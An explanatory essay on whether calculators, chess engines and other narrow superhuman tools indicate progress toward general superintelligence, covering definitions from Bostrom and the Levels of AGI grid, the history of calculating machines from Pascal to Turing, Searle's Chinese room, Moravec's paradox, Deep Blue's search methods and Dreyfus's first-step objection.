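# Narrow superhuman tools and general superintelligence: what calculators, chess programs and search engines show

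## What it means to say that a calculator exceeds human intelligence

Superintelligence is a hypothetical level of intelligence far above the human one in nearly every kind of mental work, but machines that beat people at one kind of mental work are old and common. A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more accurately than any person, a search engine finds a document among billions of pages in under a second, and in 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Few people call any of these machines superintelligent. Philosophers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about why, and about whether such machines are evidence of how a superintelligence might arise. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because writers use the words "intelligence" and "superhuman" in different senses.

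### The argument from the calculator

A calculator is better at arithmetic than any person, and arithmetic takes intelligence when people do it. It seems to follow that an ordinary calculator already has superhuman intelligence.

Writers have used this argument for quite different purposes. *Superintelligence is coming soon*, a page on AI Myths, a site that criticises inflated claims about AI, argues that defining superintelligence as simply exceeding human intelligence is too loose, because a basic calculator meets that definition and a dog that catches drug smugglers arguably does too. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) calls the calculator "a genius in math" and grants that a search engine has a memory no person can match, but observes that nobody calls Google a superhuman AI, because people can still do many things better. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, in a letter titled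 *AGI Progress Report*, used the comparison to lower expectations about language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text. Ng wrote when these models were still notorious for shallow reasoning, and allowed that they had some superhuman abilities "just as a calculator" has in arithmetic.

Others draw this conclusion seriously. The Effective Altruism Forum post *is superintelligence here already* concludes that AI "has already far surpassed our own level of intelligence" because AlphaZero mastered chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself.

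None of these writers disputes that the machines perform as described, but they disagree about what "intelligence" means. If it means skill, or how well a system does a given task, the conclusion is true but uninteresting, since it only repeats that calculators are better than people at arithmetic. If it means breadth, or how many different tasks a system can do, the conclusion does not follow, because both premises concern a single task. The argument seems startling only to someone who accepts the premises in the sense of skill and understands the conclusion in the sense of breadth.

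The two senses are easy to confuse because in people they tend to go together. A bookkeeper who can add up a column of figures can usually also read the invoices, notice that one looks wrong and phone the supplier, so her skill at sums is fair evidence of other abilities. A calculator can add up the column but do none of the rest. Animals' abilities can be uneven too. Kelly's example is a squirrel, which remembers for years where it put several thousand acorns, something no person could do, but has other abilities much weaker than ours.

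*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a forum essay from December 2018, identifies three senses of "intelligence" in philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*: the ability to do most or all of the mental tasks that humans can do, a single measurable quantity of general mental power, and skill at prediction and planning. It objects that Bostrom's argument about dangerous machines relies on different senses at different steps. A calculator can do almost none of the mental tasks that humans can do, would score close to zero on any test of general mental power it could take, and makes no plans. It exceeds people only in a fourth sense, skill at one stated task.

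### Narrow, general and superhuman

A narrow system performs well in one task or a small family of tasks and cannot act outside it. Calculators, chess programs and AlphaFold are all narrow. AlphaFold, made by Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. It is also a specialised system, meaning a narrow system deliberately built or trained for one domain. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay on AI policy, adds that narrow AI lacks transfer, the improvement at one task that comes from learning another. Learning chess helps a person pick up draughts faster, but a chess program usually gains no such benefit. AI Myths notes that even a small change in the rules can make such a program useless, where a human player would adapt.

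In 2005, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil went further and built both premises of the calculator argument into his definition of "narrow AI": it performs a specific function that once required human intelligence, and performs it at human level or better. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that narrow AI still ranks below people on the usual scale, even though it beats them at its task, so the ranking must rest on the range of tasks. Their examples are two machines that are good at their own tasks but not at each other's. A self-driving car cannot submit a legal chess move even with the board in full view of its cameras, and the best chess program cannot find its way to city hall.

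General intelligence is the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environment, including unfamiliar ones. This definition, which is close to the one Chilson and Schwitzgebel adopt, makes general intelligence a matter of degree. People have a great deal of it, but they fail almost immediately in the deep sea or interstellar space, and none of them can work out a hundred digits of pi in their head. AlphaZero, which plays three board games, is a little more general than Deep Blue, which played only chess, but it is still very narrow compared with a six-year-old.

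"Superhuman" means better than the best human at a stated task, under stated conditions. The forum post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* argues that a superhuman player need not be perfect. Stockfish, a leading chess engine, beats every human player, but a commenter on the post describes composed puzzles hundreds of moves deep in which a person can see the solution because every move is forced, while engines struggle with the number of possible continuations. The conditions must also specify which tools the human may use. An accountant with a calculator multiplies exactly as well as the calculator does, so the calculator is superhuman only compared with people who work unaided.

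The "Levels of AGI" grid, proposed by Morris and colleagues, rates skill and breadth on separate axes (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). Skill is graded by the share of people a system outperforms. In *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024), a "competent" system outperforms more than 50 per cent of people, an "expert" one more than 90, a "virtuoso" one more than 99, and a "superhuman" one all of them. Breadth runs from narrow to general. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a version of the grid that lists AlphaFold, AlphaZero and Stockfish as superhuman and narrow. The cell for systems that are both superhuman and general is labelled "artificial superintelligence", with a note that nobody has achieved it.

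The grid puts calculator software in the bottom row, "No AI", and so gives it no grade for skill. This avoids the calculator argument by not counting the calculator as AI, but it doesn't explain why beating everyone at chess should earn the top grade when beating everyone at long division earns none. The grid also puts AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that defeated leading Go professionals, one grade below superhuman, next to Deep Blue. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* instead rates AlphaGo superhuman at Go and not even competent at anything else, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) counts both programs as superhuman at their games. Even for a board game with a clear winner, the label depends on the comparison a writer has in mind.

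### Where Bostrom draws the line

In a 2014 book, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". In a passage from the same book that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, he wrote that machines and animals already outperform people in narrow domains: bats are better at interpreting sonar, calculators at arithmetic, and chess programs at chess. He wrote that software would continue to overtake people at one specific task after another, and that such specialised systems would have many uses. He reserved the term for broader systems because, in his view, certain profound issues arise only with machines that have "enough general intelligence to substitute for humans across the board".

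Bostrom reserves the word "superintelligence" for machines that could take over any human job, including research and strategy, because he thinks they would change the world in ways that no collection of better calculators has. He does not deny that a calculator is better than people at sums, or claim that sums need no intelligence. A critic could use the word differently without getting any fact wrong. Bostrom's earlier paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* allows for domain-specific "superintelligences", in quotation marks, but sets them aside as a separate subject.

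The test in the earlier paper also requires more than breadth. Deep Blue fails it because it is smart only at chess and, even there, was not vastly better than the best humans. Corporations and the scientific community also fail. They accomplish things that no individual could, but Bostrom held that they are too loosely integrated to count as intellects, and in many fields they do worse than one person. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". He also connected breadth with independence. A specialised system might handle only a restricted set of problems, whereas a general superintelligence could make its own plans and might be better understood as an agent than as a tool. A tool, such as a calculator, returns an answer and leaves the action to its user, while an agent chooses and carries out actions toward a goal.

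In a lecture at Gresham College, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) explained that Bostrom's definition requires many domains because computers have long outperformed people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess. Wilks also used the calculator to challenge Bostrom's idea that speed is one way an intellect can be superior. Very fast calculators have existed for decades, so speed alone cannot be enough. That is true, but it does little to weaken Bostrom's account. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, describes a "speed superintelligence" as a system that does what a human does, only faster. Such a system has human breadth as well as speed, and a calculator lacks that breadth.

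Researchers still distinguish superhuman ability in one domain from superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, June 2026), a report mainly from Google DeepMind, uses "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) to mean superhuman general intelligence, and excludes AlphaFold and AlphaGo by name because each is superhuman in a single domain. Its definition is loosely based on a formal measure that averages performance over a vast range of tasks, and its threshold is higher than Bostrom's. An ASI should reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years, and should need a tenth of the time or less.

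The human side of the comparison is fixed exactly, down to the technology of 2010, because people become more capable as their tools improve. Otherwise, a threshold relative to "humans" would move whenever someone invented a better tool. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by building one and asking it, just as an accountant can match a calculator at arithmetic by using one.

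### Six ways to point toward superintelligence

A definition of superintelligence determines which machines qualify, but not whether the machines that do not qualify help lead to ones that do. People who say that calculators, chess programs or search engines "point toward" general superintelligence can mean at least six things.

1. Narrow and general ability lie on one scale, with the calculator low on it and a superintelligence high. A child who can swim one width of the pool and a woman who swims the English Channel are doing the same thing, and differ in how far they get.
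2. The method behind a narrow success also works elsewhere. A student who learns French vocabulary from flashcards can learn the bones of the hand with them too.
3. The narrow tool becomes a part of a general system. An accountant decides which sums a tax return needs and leaves the sums to the calculator on her desk.
4. Many narrow tools together amount to a general system. No shop on a high street sells everything, but a shopper who walks the length of it can buy nearly anything.
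5. A narrow skill, such as skill at AI research, serves to build a general system. A lathe only shapes metal, and a workshop with a lathe can make parts for machines that do quite different work.
6. Success at a narrow task proves that human performance is no ceiling. A car that overtakes the fastest sprinter shows that human legs do not set the limit of speed on a road.

Most of these claims have had open supporters. Kurzweil expected narrow AI to become steadily less narrow as engineers refined and combined their methods, which is a version of the single-scale claim. *Superintelligence 5* lists powerful dedicated software among the advantages of a digital mind. Such software would handle domains in which people must rely on slow general reasoning, much as people already have dedicated machinery for vision, so the narrow tool would be a component of the mind. The same summary describes a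 "collective superintelligence" that consists of many smaller intellects. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so could design its own successors. The fifth claim uses the same step but requires the first machine to have only the one skill. Genewein and colleagues include this kind of recursive improvement among four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. The 2011 essay *plenty of room above us* cites how far machines have surpassed people at arithmetic as a sign of how much room there is above human ability.

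A person can accept some of the six and reject others. Kelly denies that intelligence lies on a single scale. He still expects engineers to combine narrow kinds of machine thinking into larger complexes that solve problems people cannot, but he denies that any one of these will ever do everything better than people. He compares them to the machines of the industrial revolution, which as a class surpass people in strength, speed and precision, although no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. Someone else might hold that the calculator shows human ability is not the upper limit in arithmetic, and also that its adding circuits are useless for anything else.

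## Calculating machines and the standing of arithmetic, 1642 to 1998

For most of recorded history, people regarded arithmetic, like reading and writing, as a skill of a trained mind. By about 1970, it had almost ceased to count as intellectual work, according to the historian Lorraine Daston in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* (2017). Arithmetic began to lose its prestige while people still did nearly all of it by hand, so calculating machines alone don't explain the decline.

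### How a machine adds

A mechanical adder has one wheel for each digit, so a three-digit machine has wheels for hundreds, tens and units. Each wheel has ten positions, 0 to 9. To add 145 to 278, the user sets the wheels to 2, 7 and 8, then enters 145 one digit at a time.

1. The user turns the units wheel five steps, from 8 through 9, 0, 1 and 2 to 3. As the wheel passes from 9 to 0, a peg on it pushes the tens wheel forward one step, from 7 to 8. This is the carry.
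2. The user turns the tens wheel four steps, from 8 through 9, 0 and 1 to 2. As it passes from 9 to 0, its own peg pushes the hundreds wheel from 2 to 3.
3. The user turns the hundreds wheel one step, from 3 to 4. The wheels now show 423.

The machine adds by counting steps on its wheels and carrying with its pegs, so no part of it stores the fact that 8 and 5 make 13. With enough wheels, it can add numbers of any length. A peg in good order pushes the next wheel every time, whereas a child doing the same sum may forget to carry.

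The metalwork is the hard part of building a mechanical adder. *Calculating Machines* (Whipple and Ludgate, 1914) describes the simplest arrangement, in which the wheels are always in gear, as in a clock. The figures then change gradually, so at eighteen minutes past three the hour hand points almost a third of the way from 3 to 4. In an adder that works by pegs, the wheels have to stop on whole digits, and each carry has to pass from one wheel to the next. Adding 1 to 999 turns every wheel at once, and a little friction can spoil the result.

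### What Pascal and Leibniz claimed for their machines

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal began designing an adding machine in 1642, when he was nineteen. His father collected taxes in Rouen, and My Time Machines' *Blaise Pascal* describes the father and his helpers recalculating taxes until two or three in the morning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blaise Pascal* dates the first prototype to 1645. Few people bought the machine. Daston told Gross in *An interview with Lorraine Daston* that Pascal suggested checking its results by hand, which removed much of the benefit of using it.

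Pascal wrote in *Pensées*, his posthumous collection of notes, that "all the dignity of man consists in thought," so he had reason to care what his machine had in common with a mind. In another note he wrote that the arithmetical machine comes closer to thought than anything animals do, but he saw nothing in it that would justify saying it has a will, as people say animals have. He therefore did not rank the machine and animals on a single scale.

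The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz wanted a machine that could also multiply and divide. A pedometer gave him the idea that machinery could do all of arithmetic, and in 1673 he showed the Royal Society in London a working model that multiplied by repeated addition. *Leibniz On Computers* quotes his 1685 manuscript, which describes a machine that multiplies with no mental labour and divides with almost none. He thought it "unworthy of excellent men to lose hours like slaves in the labour of calculation", and added that with the machine they could safely leave the work to anyone else.

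Leibniz also believed that much of human reasoning was a kind of calculation. He thought that, with a sufficiently exact language, two people in a dispute could say "let us calculate". Together, his two ideas imply that a machine could settle arguments without any mental labour. Few people drew that conclusion at the time, and Daston notes that calculating machines rarely inspired visions of machine intelligence in the eighteenth century. Their makers promised to relieve the mind of drudgery, which a machine could do without having a mind.

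### Calculation as factory work

A way of organising people decisively changed the standing of arithmetic. In 1791 the French engineer Gaspard de Prony set out to calculate some 200,000 logarithms to at least fourteen decimal places, as a monument to the new metric system. He had read Adam Smith's account of a pin factory, where each worker performs one small step, and decided to produce logarithms the same way. A few distinguished mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight "algebraicists" turned the formulas into numerical procedures, and seventy or eighty workers who knew only elementary arithmetic did the adding and subtracting, in duplicate to catch errors. According to a legend that Daston repeated to Gross, many of these workers were cooks and hairdressers whose aristocratic employers had fled or been guillotined.

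The procedure relied on a property of many mathematical tables, seen most simply in the square numbers. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 differ by 3, 5, 7 and 9, and those differences always grow by 2. Someone who doesn't know how to square a number can therefore extend the table. The next difference is 9 + 2 = 11, and the next square is 25 + 11 = 36. Logarithms need more layers of differences and fresh starting values at intervals, but the work between those starting values is all addition and subtraction.

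Prony reported that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the workers of "most limited intelligence", who he thought led an almost automatic existence. The English mathematician and political economist Charles Babbage often repeated this remark. He reasoned that if people who gave the work no thought did it best, a machine could do it too, and he designed his Difference Engine to carry out the additions.

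Prony's remark is a manager's impression of his poorest employees, and other evidence Daston collects makes it doubtful that the work was mindless. Until the mid-twentieth century, "computer" usually meant a person. Edwin Dunkin became one at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich in 1838, aged seventeen, and spent his first day calculating positions of Mercury on printed forms from eight in the morning to eight at night. The year before, the Greenwich computers had refused to work an extra hour a day on Halley's Comet, saying that their regular hours already demanded more than enough "oppressive and tedious application of the mind".

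Machines did not end the mental strain of calculation. The first commercially successful calculator, the Arithmometer, dates from 1820, but its makers had sold only about 500 by 1865. In the 1930s the office that produced Britain's *Nautical Almanac*, a book of tables for navigators, replaced its well-paid human computers, who worked at home, with young unmarried women operating machines. One plan for calculating the Moon's positions with punched cards would have cost £607, against £500 by the old method, and required operators to punch twelve million figures. The office's new methods eventually cost at least a fifth less than the old ones. When psychologists tested operators of calculating machines on the French railways in 1931, they found that each calculation took sixteen steps and that the operator could not let her attention drift during any of them. Psychologists of the period regarded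 such sustained, deliberate attention as the highest expression of consciousness.

Skill at mental arithmetic lost its prestige too. Biographers had treated the childhood feats of Gauss and Ampère as early signs of mathematical genius. In the 1890s the psychologist Alfred Binet tested two calculating prodigies in his Paris laboratory, and from his results and earlier reports he concluded that such people were usually unremarkable in other ways. One of them lost to a department-store cashier at multiplying small numbers, though he beat all the cashiers at multiplying long ones. By then prodigies were appearing in vaudeville. Daston concludes that calculating machines did a good deal to make human calculators look mechanical but little to make machines look intelligent.

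### The universal machine

Pascal's adder could only add, and the Difference Engine could only extend tables by differences. In the 1830s Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, which did not have this restriction. It had a "store" to hold numbers and a "mill" to operate on them, and punched cards specified the operations and their order. The machine could repeat or skip a group of steps depending on its latest result. A new set of cards would give it a new task. Babbage never built it, and a survey of calculating machines in 1905 consigned it to "fairyland". Ada Lovelace, who published a long commentary on the design in 1843, wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything, but could do whatever people knew how to order it to do.

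The English mathematician Alan Turing gave the idea an exact form in his 1936 paper *On Computable Numbers*. He started from a person calculating with pencil and paper and reduced the work to its smallest steps. His imaginary machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule specifies, for a given symbol and internal state, what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. The table determines what the machine calculates, such as a sum or a product.

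Turing then observed that a table of rules can itself be written as a string of symbols and put on the tape. He described a universal machine, with a fixed table of its own, that reads the description of any other machine and does what that machine would do. An ordinary computer is a universal machine, except that its memory is limited. In the same paper, he proved that there are problems no such machine can solve, such as determining, for every possible program, whether it will ever print a particular symbol.

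A universal machine is general in a different sense from a person. A computer does nothing without a program, and one running an adding program is as narrow as Pascal's calculator. People can often handle an unfamiliar task on their own, but early computers needed a programmer to work out what to do and write it down. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, writes that a universal machine may need ten or more times the resources of one built for the task, but its owner can reprogram it instead of replacing it when the task changes.

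Prony's algebraicists did a programmer's work, breaking a formula into steps that someone else could follow without understanding it. Daston calls this ability "analytical intelligence" and finds it again at the *Nautical Almanac*. Before the *Almanac* used machines, its superintendent, Leslie Comrie, could tell a single experienced human computer to "do the Moon Transit" and wait four or five months for the result. With machines, he had to divide the job among six or seven people and write them 100 to 120 sets of instructions. Electronic computers eventually took over the calculating, but people still had to plan it. Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us about the Future of AI*, an opinion piece, observes that NASA's programmers, mathematicians and computational physicists far outnumber the human computers it employed in the 1960s.

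A program that learns takes over some of the programmer's work. In 1950, Turing proposed writing a program like a child's mind and then educating it. Moravec recounts that programmers hand-built detectors for parts of letters in early software for reading printed text, but that by the 1990s such software learned unusual typefaces from examples. People still had to choose the task and supply the examples.

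### Whether calculating is thinking

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing called the question whether machines can think too meaningless to deserve discussion, and replaced it with a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He considered the objection that the interrogator could identify the machine by setting arithmetic problems, because its "deadly accuracy" would give it away. He replied that a machine programmed for the test would make deliberate mistakes. In his sample conversation, the answerer is asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, waits about thirty seconds and gives 105,621 instead of the correct 105,721.

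Turing's test measures resemblance to a person, so superhuman skill is a handicap in it. Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, makes the point with a joke in which a company unveils a human-level AI. A customer asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and it fails. The company explains that most people would fail too. Yampolskiy concludes that "human-level" and "general" are different standards, since human abilities cover only some of the tasks that a machine could learn.

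An adding machine fails Turing's test because it can only answer questions about addition. The wheels inside it are irrelevant, since Turing judged machines by what they do. The American philosopher John Searle thought this was the wrong way to judge them. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with an English rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to one another. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes back excellent answers without understanding any Chinese. Searle argued that a computer only follows rules of this kind, and that running a program therefore cannot be enough for understanding.

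Searle applied the same reasoning to calculators. People say that an adding machine "knows how" to add and that an automatic door "knows" when to open, and he took both remarks as figures of speech. In the literal sense, he wrote, the adding machine understands "exactly nothing". On this view, the figure 423 on its wheels refers to sheep or francs only because someone reads it that way.

The main reply to Searle is that he should have asked about the whole system, which includes the man, the rulebook and the paper he writes on. That system may understand Chinese even though the man does not, just as Pascal's machine adds 278 and 145 although no single wheel in it does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then contain the entire system and still understand no Chinese. Defenders of the reply respond that the man's brain would then support a second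 understanding that he does not share, much as a computer can run a program that the rest of its software has no access to.

Searle and nearly all of his critics agree that Pascal's adding machine does not understand numbers. They disagree about what a machine would need in order to understand them. His critics think a larger program of the right kind might be enough, perhaps with cameras and limbs to connect its symbols to things. Searle held that no program could be enough, whatever its size. Neither position limits what a machine can accomplish. Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, so a machine that understood nothing in Searle's sense could still meet his definition.

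### The AI effect

The "AI effect" is the tendency for a task to stop counting as intelligent once machines can do it. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the remark that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. AI researchers usually mention the effect to complain that when a machine does a task critics said would prove it intelligent, the critics name another. But the critics may also have learned something. If they assumed that a task required general intelligence, and a machine with no other ability then performed it, they were right to change their minds about the task.

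The complaint that critics merely moved the goalposts fits arithmetic badly, because arithmetic lost standing before machines took it over. Prony called the work "purely mechanical" some eighty years before calculating machines came into wide use, when his workers had nothing more complicated than quill pens. There was also evidence that the task did not require wider ability. Workers with only elementary arithmetic had produced a monumental set of tables, and Binet's prodigies suggested that skill at sums and wider ability do not always go together, even in people. The machines then provided the clearest case, because they could add but had no other abilities.

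Arithmetic lost some of its standing for worse reasons. Employers gave the work first to schoolboys and then to women, because both were cheap to hire, and part of the contempt for calculation was contempt for the people who did it. An adding machine shows that a system can get sums right without general intelligence, but it does not show that people use none of theirs when they add.

Electronic computers briefly reversed the trend. Moravec recalls that when they first calculated like thousands of mathematicians, people hailed them as "giant brains". He says the impression faded because the machines proved stupid at everything else, and because people can follow each small step of a long calculation, which makes the whole look mechanical. Failure at other tasks is good evidence that the machines lacked breadth, but visible steps are much weaker evidence that they lacked intelligence because,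 as Moravec points out, a human brain does not look intelligent under a microscope either.

### Moravec's landscape

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, described the order in which machines would match human abilities by comparing computing power to water slowly flooding a landscape. Arithmetic and rote memorisation lay in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. By 1998 the water had reached the foothills, where it had most recently covered chess. It had begun to cover the lowlands half a century earlier, "driving out human calculators and record clerks". Moravec expected it to cover the peaks within another fifty years.

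The order in which tasks are difficult for computers is nearly the reverse of the order for people. Long division takes people years of schooling, whereas almost every child learns to walk and to recognise faces. Researchers call this pattern Moravec's paradox, and Moravec explained it by evolution. Animals that saw and moved well found food and escaped danger, so hundreds of millions of years of selection improved those abilities. According to his essay *The Universal Robot*, the kind of reasoning that chess requires may be less than a hundred thousand years old, and the parts of the brain that do it are poorly organised. Arithmetic feels harder than perception because the brain has enormous machinery for perception and almost none for arithmetic.

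To estimate how much machinery, Moravec compared the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, with computer programs that do a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, some ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1,000,000,000 instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so scaling up the retina's speed gives 100 trillion instructions per second for the whole brain. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, calls this a "risky extrapolation", and it assumes that the rest of the brain works about as hard for its size as the retina. Even with a large error, the estimate would still be far above a person's speed at deliberate calculation, which he put at less than one instruction per second.

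Multiplying 47 by 86 takes four products of single digits and a few additions. Many people need pencil and paper for it, while a pocket calculator finishes before the user has released the key. Suppose the same person then catches a ball that is in the air for two seconds. On Moravec's figures, a computer would need two billion instructions just to reproduce what one of that person's retinas does in that time. It would still have to pick out the ball from the background, judge where it is going and move an arm to meet it.

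The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, describes the brain as solving complicated differential equations every time it catches a ball. That may overstate the mathematics, because a fielder can reach a high ball without working out its path, by running so that the angle at which he looks up at it stays constant. He must still see the ball and control his legs, however, and those tasks take the most computation. Alexander's comparison for human arithmetic is better. A girl owns a powerful gaming computer, but her parents have locked it so that it runs only the building game Minecraft. She needs a calculator for her homework, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks. It manages only a couple of operations per second, no matter how fast the computer is.

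Moravec blamed the slow progress of robots on a lack of computing power. He wrote that from 1960 to 1990 the computers available to individual AI programs stayed at about one million instructions per second, roughly the power of an insect's brain. By 1998 the figure had reached 500 million, and machines had begun to recognise speech and drive across country. The timing supports his explanation, but programs that learned from examples also spread in those years, so computing power may not have been the only cause.

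The flood also depends on universal machines. The same computer can run an adding program, a chess program and whatever program eventually controls a robot's hands, so a more powerful computer can help with all three once someone has written the programs. Extra wheels on Pascal's machine, by contrast, would only let it add longer numbers.

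## Game-playing programs and the first-step objection, 1950 to 2023

People still regarded chess as a test of intellect long after they had stopped seeing arithmetic as one. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the American mathematician Claude Shannon conceded that a chess program might have no practical use, but hoped it would act as a "wedge" for attacking similar problems of greater significance. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, early AI researchers who wrote their own chess program, had higher hopes. In 1958 they wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

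A strong human player remembers thousands of positions, makes plans, weighs risks and guesses what the opponent intends, so people had some reason to expect that a machine that played as well would need the same abilities. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter predicted that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence and a person's moods, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and preferred to talk about poetry. Ernest Davis recalled in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that the prediction had seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979. But it was definite enough to test, and Deep Blue proved it wrong in 1997.

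### How Deep Blue chose its moves

Deep Blue combined a search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies, with an evaluation function, which scores each position. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, traces this combination to the earliest days of computer chess and to a paper Turing wrote in 1952.

Suppose White can play move A or move B, and Black has two replies to each. The program scores the four resulting positions in pawns, with positive scores favoring White. Black's replies lead to +1 or +3 after A, and to −4 or +9 after B. Black will choose whichever reply is worst for White, so A is worth +1 and B is worth −4. The program therefore plays A, although B contains the best outcome of the four. This rule is called minimax, and a real program applies it to much longer sequences, working back from the last positions to the first.

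The number of positions grows very quickly. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so looking ahead twelve half-moves (six turns for each player) means scoring

30¹² ≈ 500,000,000,000,000,000 positions.

At 200 million positions a second, that would take about 84 years. Programs avoid most of the work with a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning. In the example, once the program has calculated that A guarantees +1 and has found a reply to B that gives −4, it can skip every other reply to B, because B is already worse than A. If the program always examined the best moves first, it would need only about 2 × 30⁶, or 1.5 billion, positions, which would take about seven seconds. No program orders moves that well, but even a partial reduction makes a search of this depth possible.

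IBM's engineers added a great deal to this scheme when they built Deep Blue. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) attribute its success to several things, including a chess search engine on a single chip, 480 such chips working in parallel, extra-deep searches of important lines, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games. The evaluation function recognised about 8,000 features of a position, such as a rook on an open file. According to Schaeffer's *A Gamut of Games* (2001), Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and Kasparov about two.

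Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996. Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws.

Almost everything in the machine depended on some peculiarity of chess. The rules supply a complete list of legal moves and their exact consequences, and human experts could write down most of what makes a position good. Few other problems are like this. More chess chips would not help a woman decide whether to lend money to her brother, because she has no complete list of options, cannot put a number on how the family would be affected, and may get a reply from him that she had never considered. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes the AI pioneer John McCarthy's observation that chess programs rely on the limited branching of the tree of moves.

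Hofstadter later made a different complaint. Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* quotes him as saying that we learn nothing from Deep Blue's victory about how people play chess. That is a fair complaint if the goal is to understand the human mind, but it matters less to the question of superintelligence, which Bostrom defines by performance.

### The monkey in the tree

The first-step objection is that people wrongly count success at a narrow task as progress toward general intelligence. It began with the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked on machine translation in the 1950s. Early translation programs solved many problems within a year or so, and many researchers concluded that a working system was close. Bar-Hillel replied that these had been the easiest problems and that the few remaining were very hard. He later called the mistake "the fallacy of the first step".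 He argued that getting a machine to perform a task poorly is usually far easier than getting it from there to a good performance.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus extended the objection from translation to all of AI. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus (1965) compared Simon's forecasts with the results. In 1957 Simon had said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and that machines would "in a visible future" handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. In October 1960 the chess program Simon had written with Newell and Shaw lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice.

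Dreyfus blamed the assumption that all thinking lies on one continuum, so that any improvement in a program moves it toward human intelligence. He proposed four separate kinds of intelligent activity instead:

- **Rote association**, such as looking up words in a dictionary. Computers do this well.
- **Simple formal tasks**, such as noughts and crosses or elementary logic, where a program can work everything out. Computers do these well too.
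- **Complex formal tasks**, such as chess and Go, where the rules are exact but there are too many possibilities to count. Dreyfus expected only limited success.
- **Informal tasks**, such as guessing riddles or understanding ordinary speech, where the meaning depends on context. He thought digital computers could not do these at all.

In 1963 the computer scientists Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman wrote that programs were still at the low end of a continuum of intelligence, but that nobody had shown any insurmountable obstacle along it. Dreyfus rewrote their passage in the voice of a fifteenth-century alchemist who admits that his transformations of base metals are modest so far but sees nothing to stop him from finding the philosopher's stone. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared such reasoning to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing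 on the moon.

Hubert Dreyfus was wrong about chess. A program named Mac Hack beat him in 1967, and a year later Seymour Papert replied to his arguments in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (1968). Simon predicted a computer champion thirty years too early, but a digital computer did eventually beat the champion, using the kind of counting through possible moves that Dreyfus had thought inadequate.

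Bar-Hillel's form of the first-step objection concerns how well a machine does one task. Chess is evidence against it, because programs played badly at first, improved for four decades and ended up playing superbly. Dreyfus's form concerns breadth, and Deep Blue's victory did not refute it, because Deep Blue was no better at guessing a riddle than the weak programs of 1960. *A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus, 2012) uses the image of a climber who has reached the top of a hill, which gives him no assurance that he will reach the sky if he keeps going.

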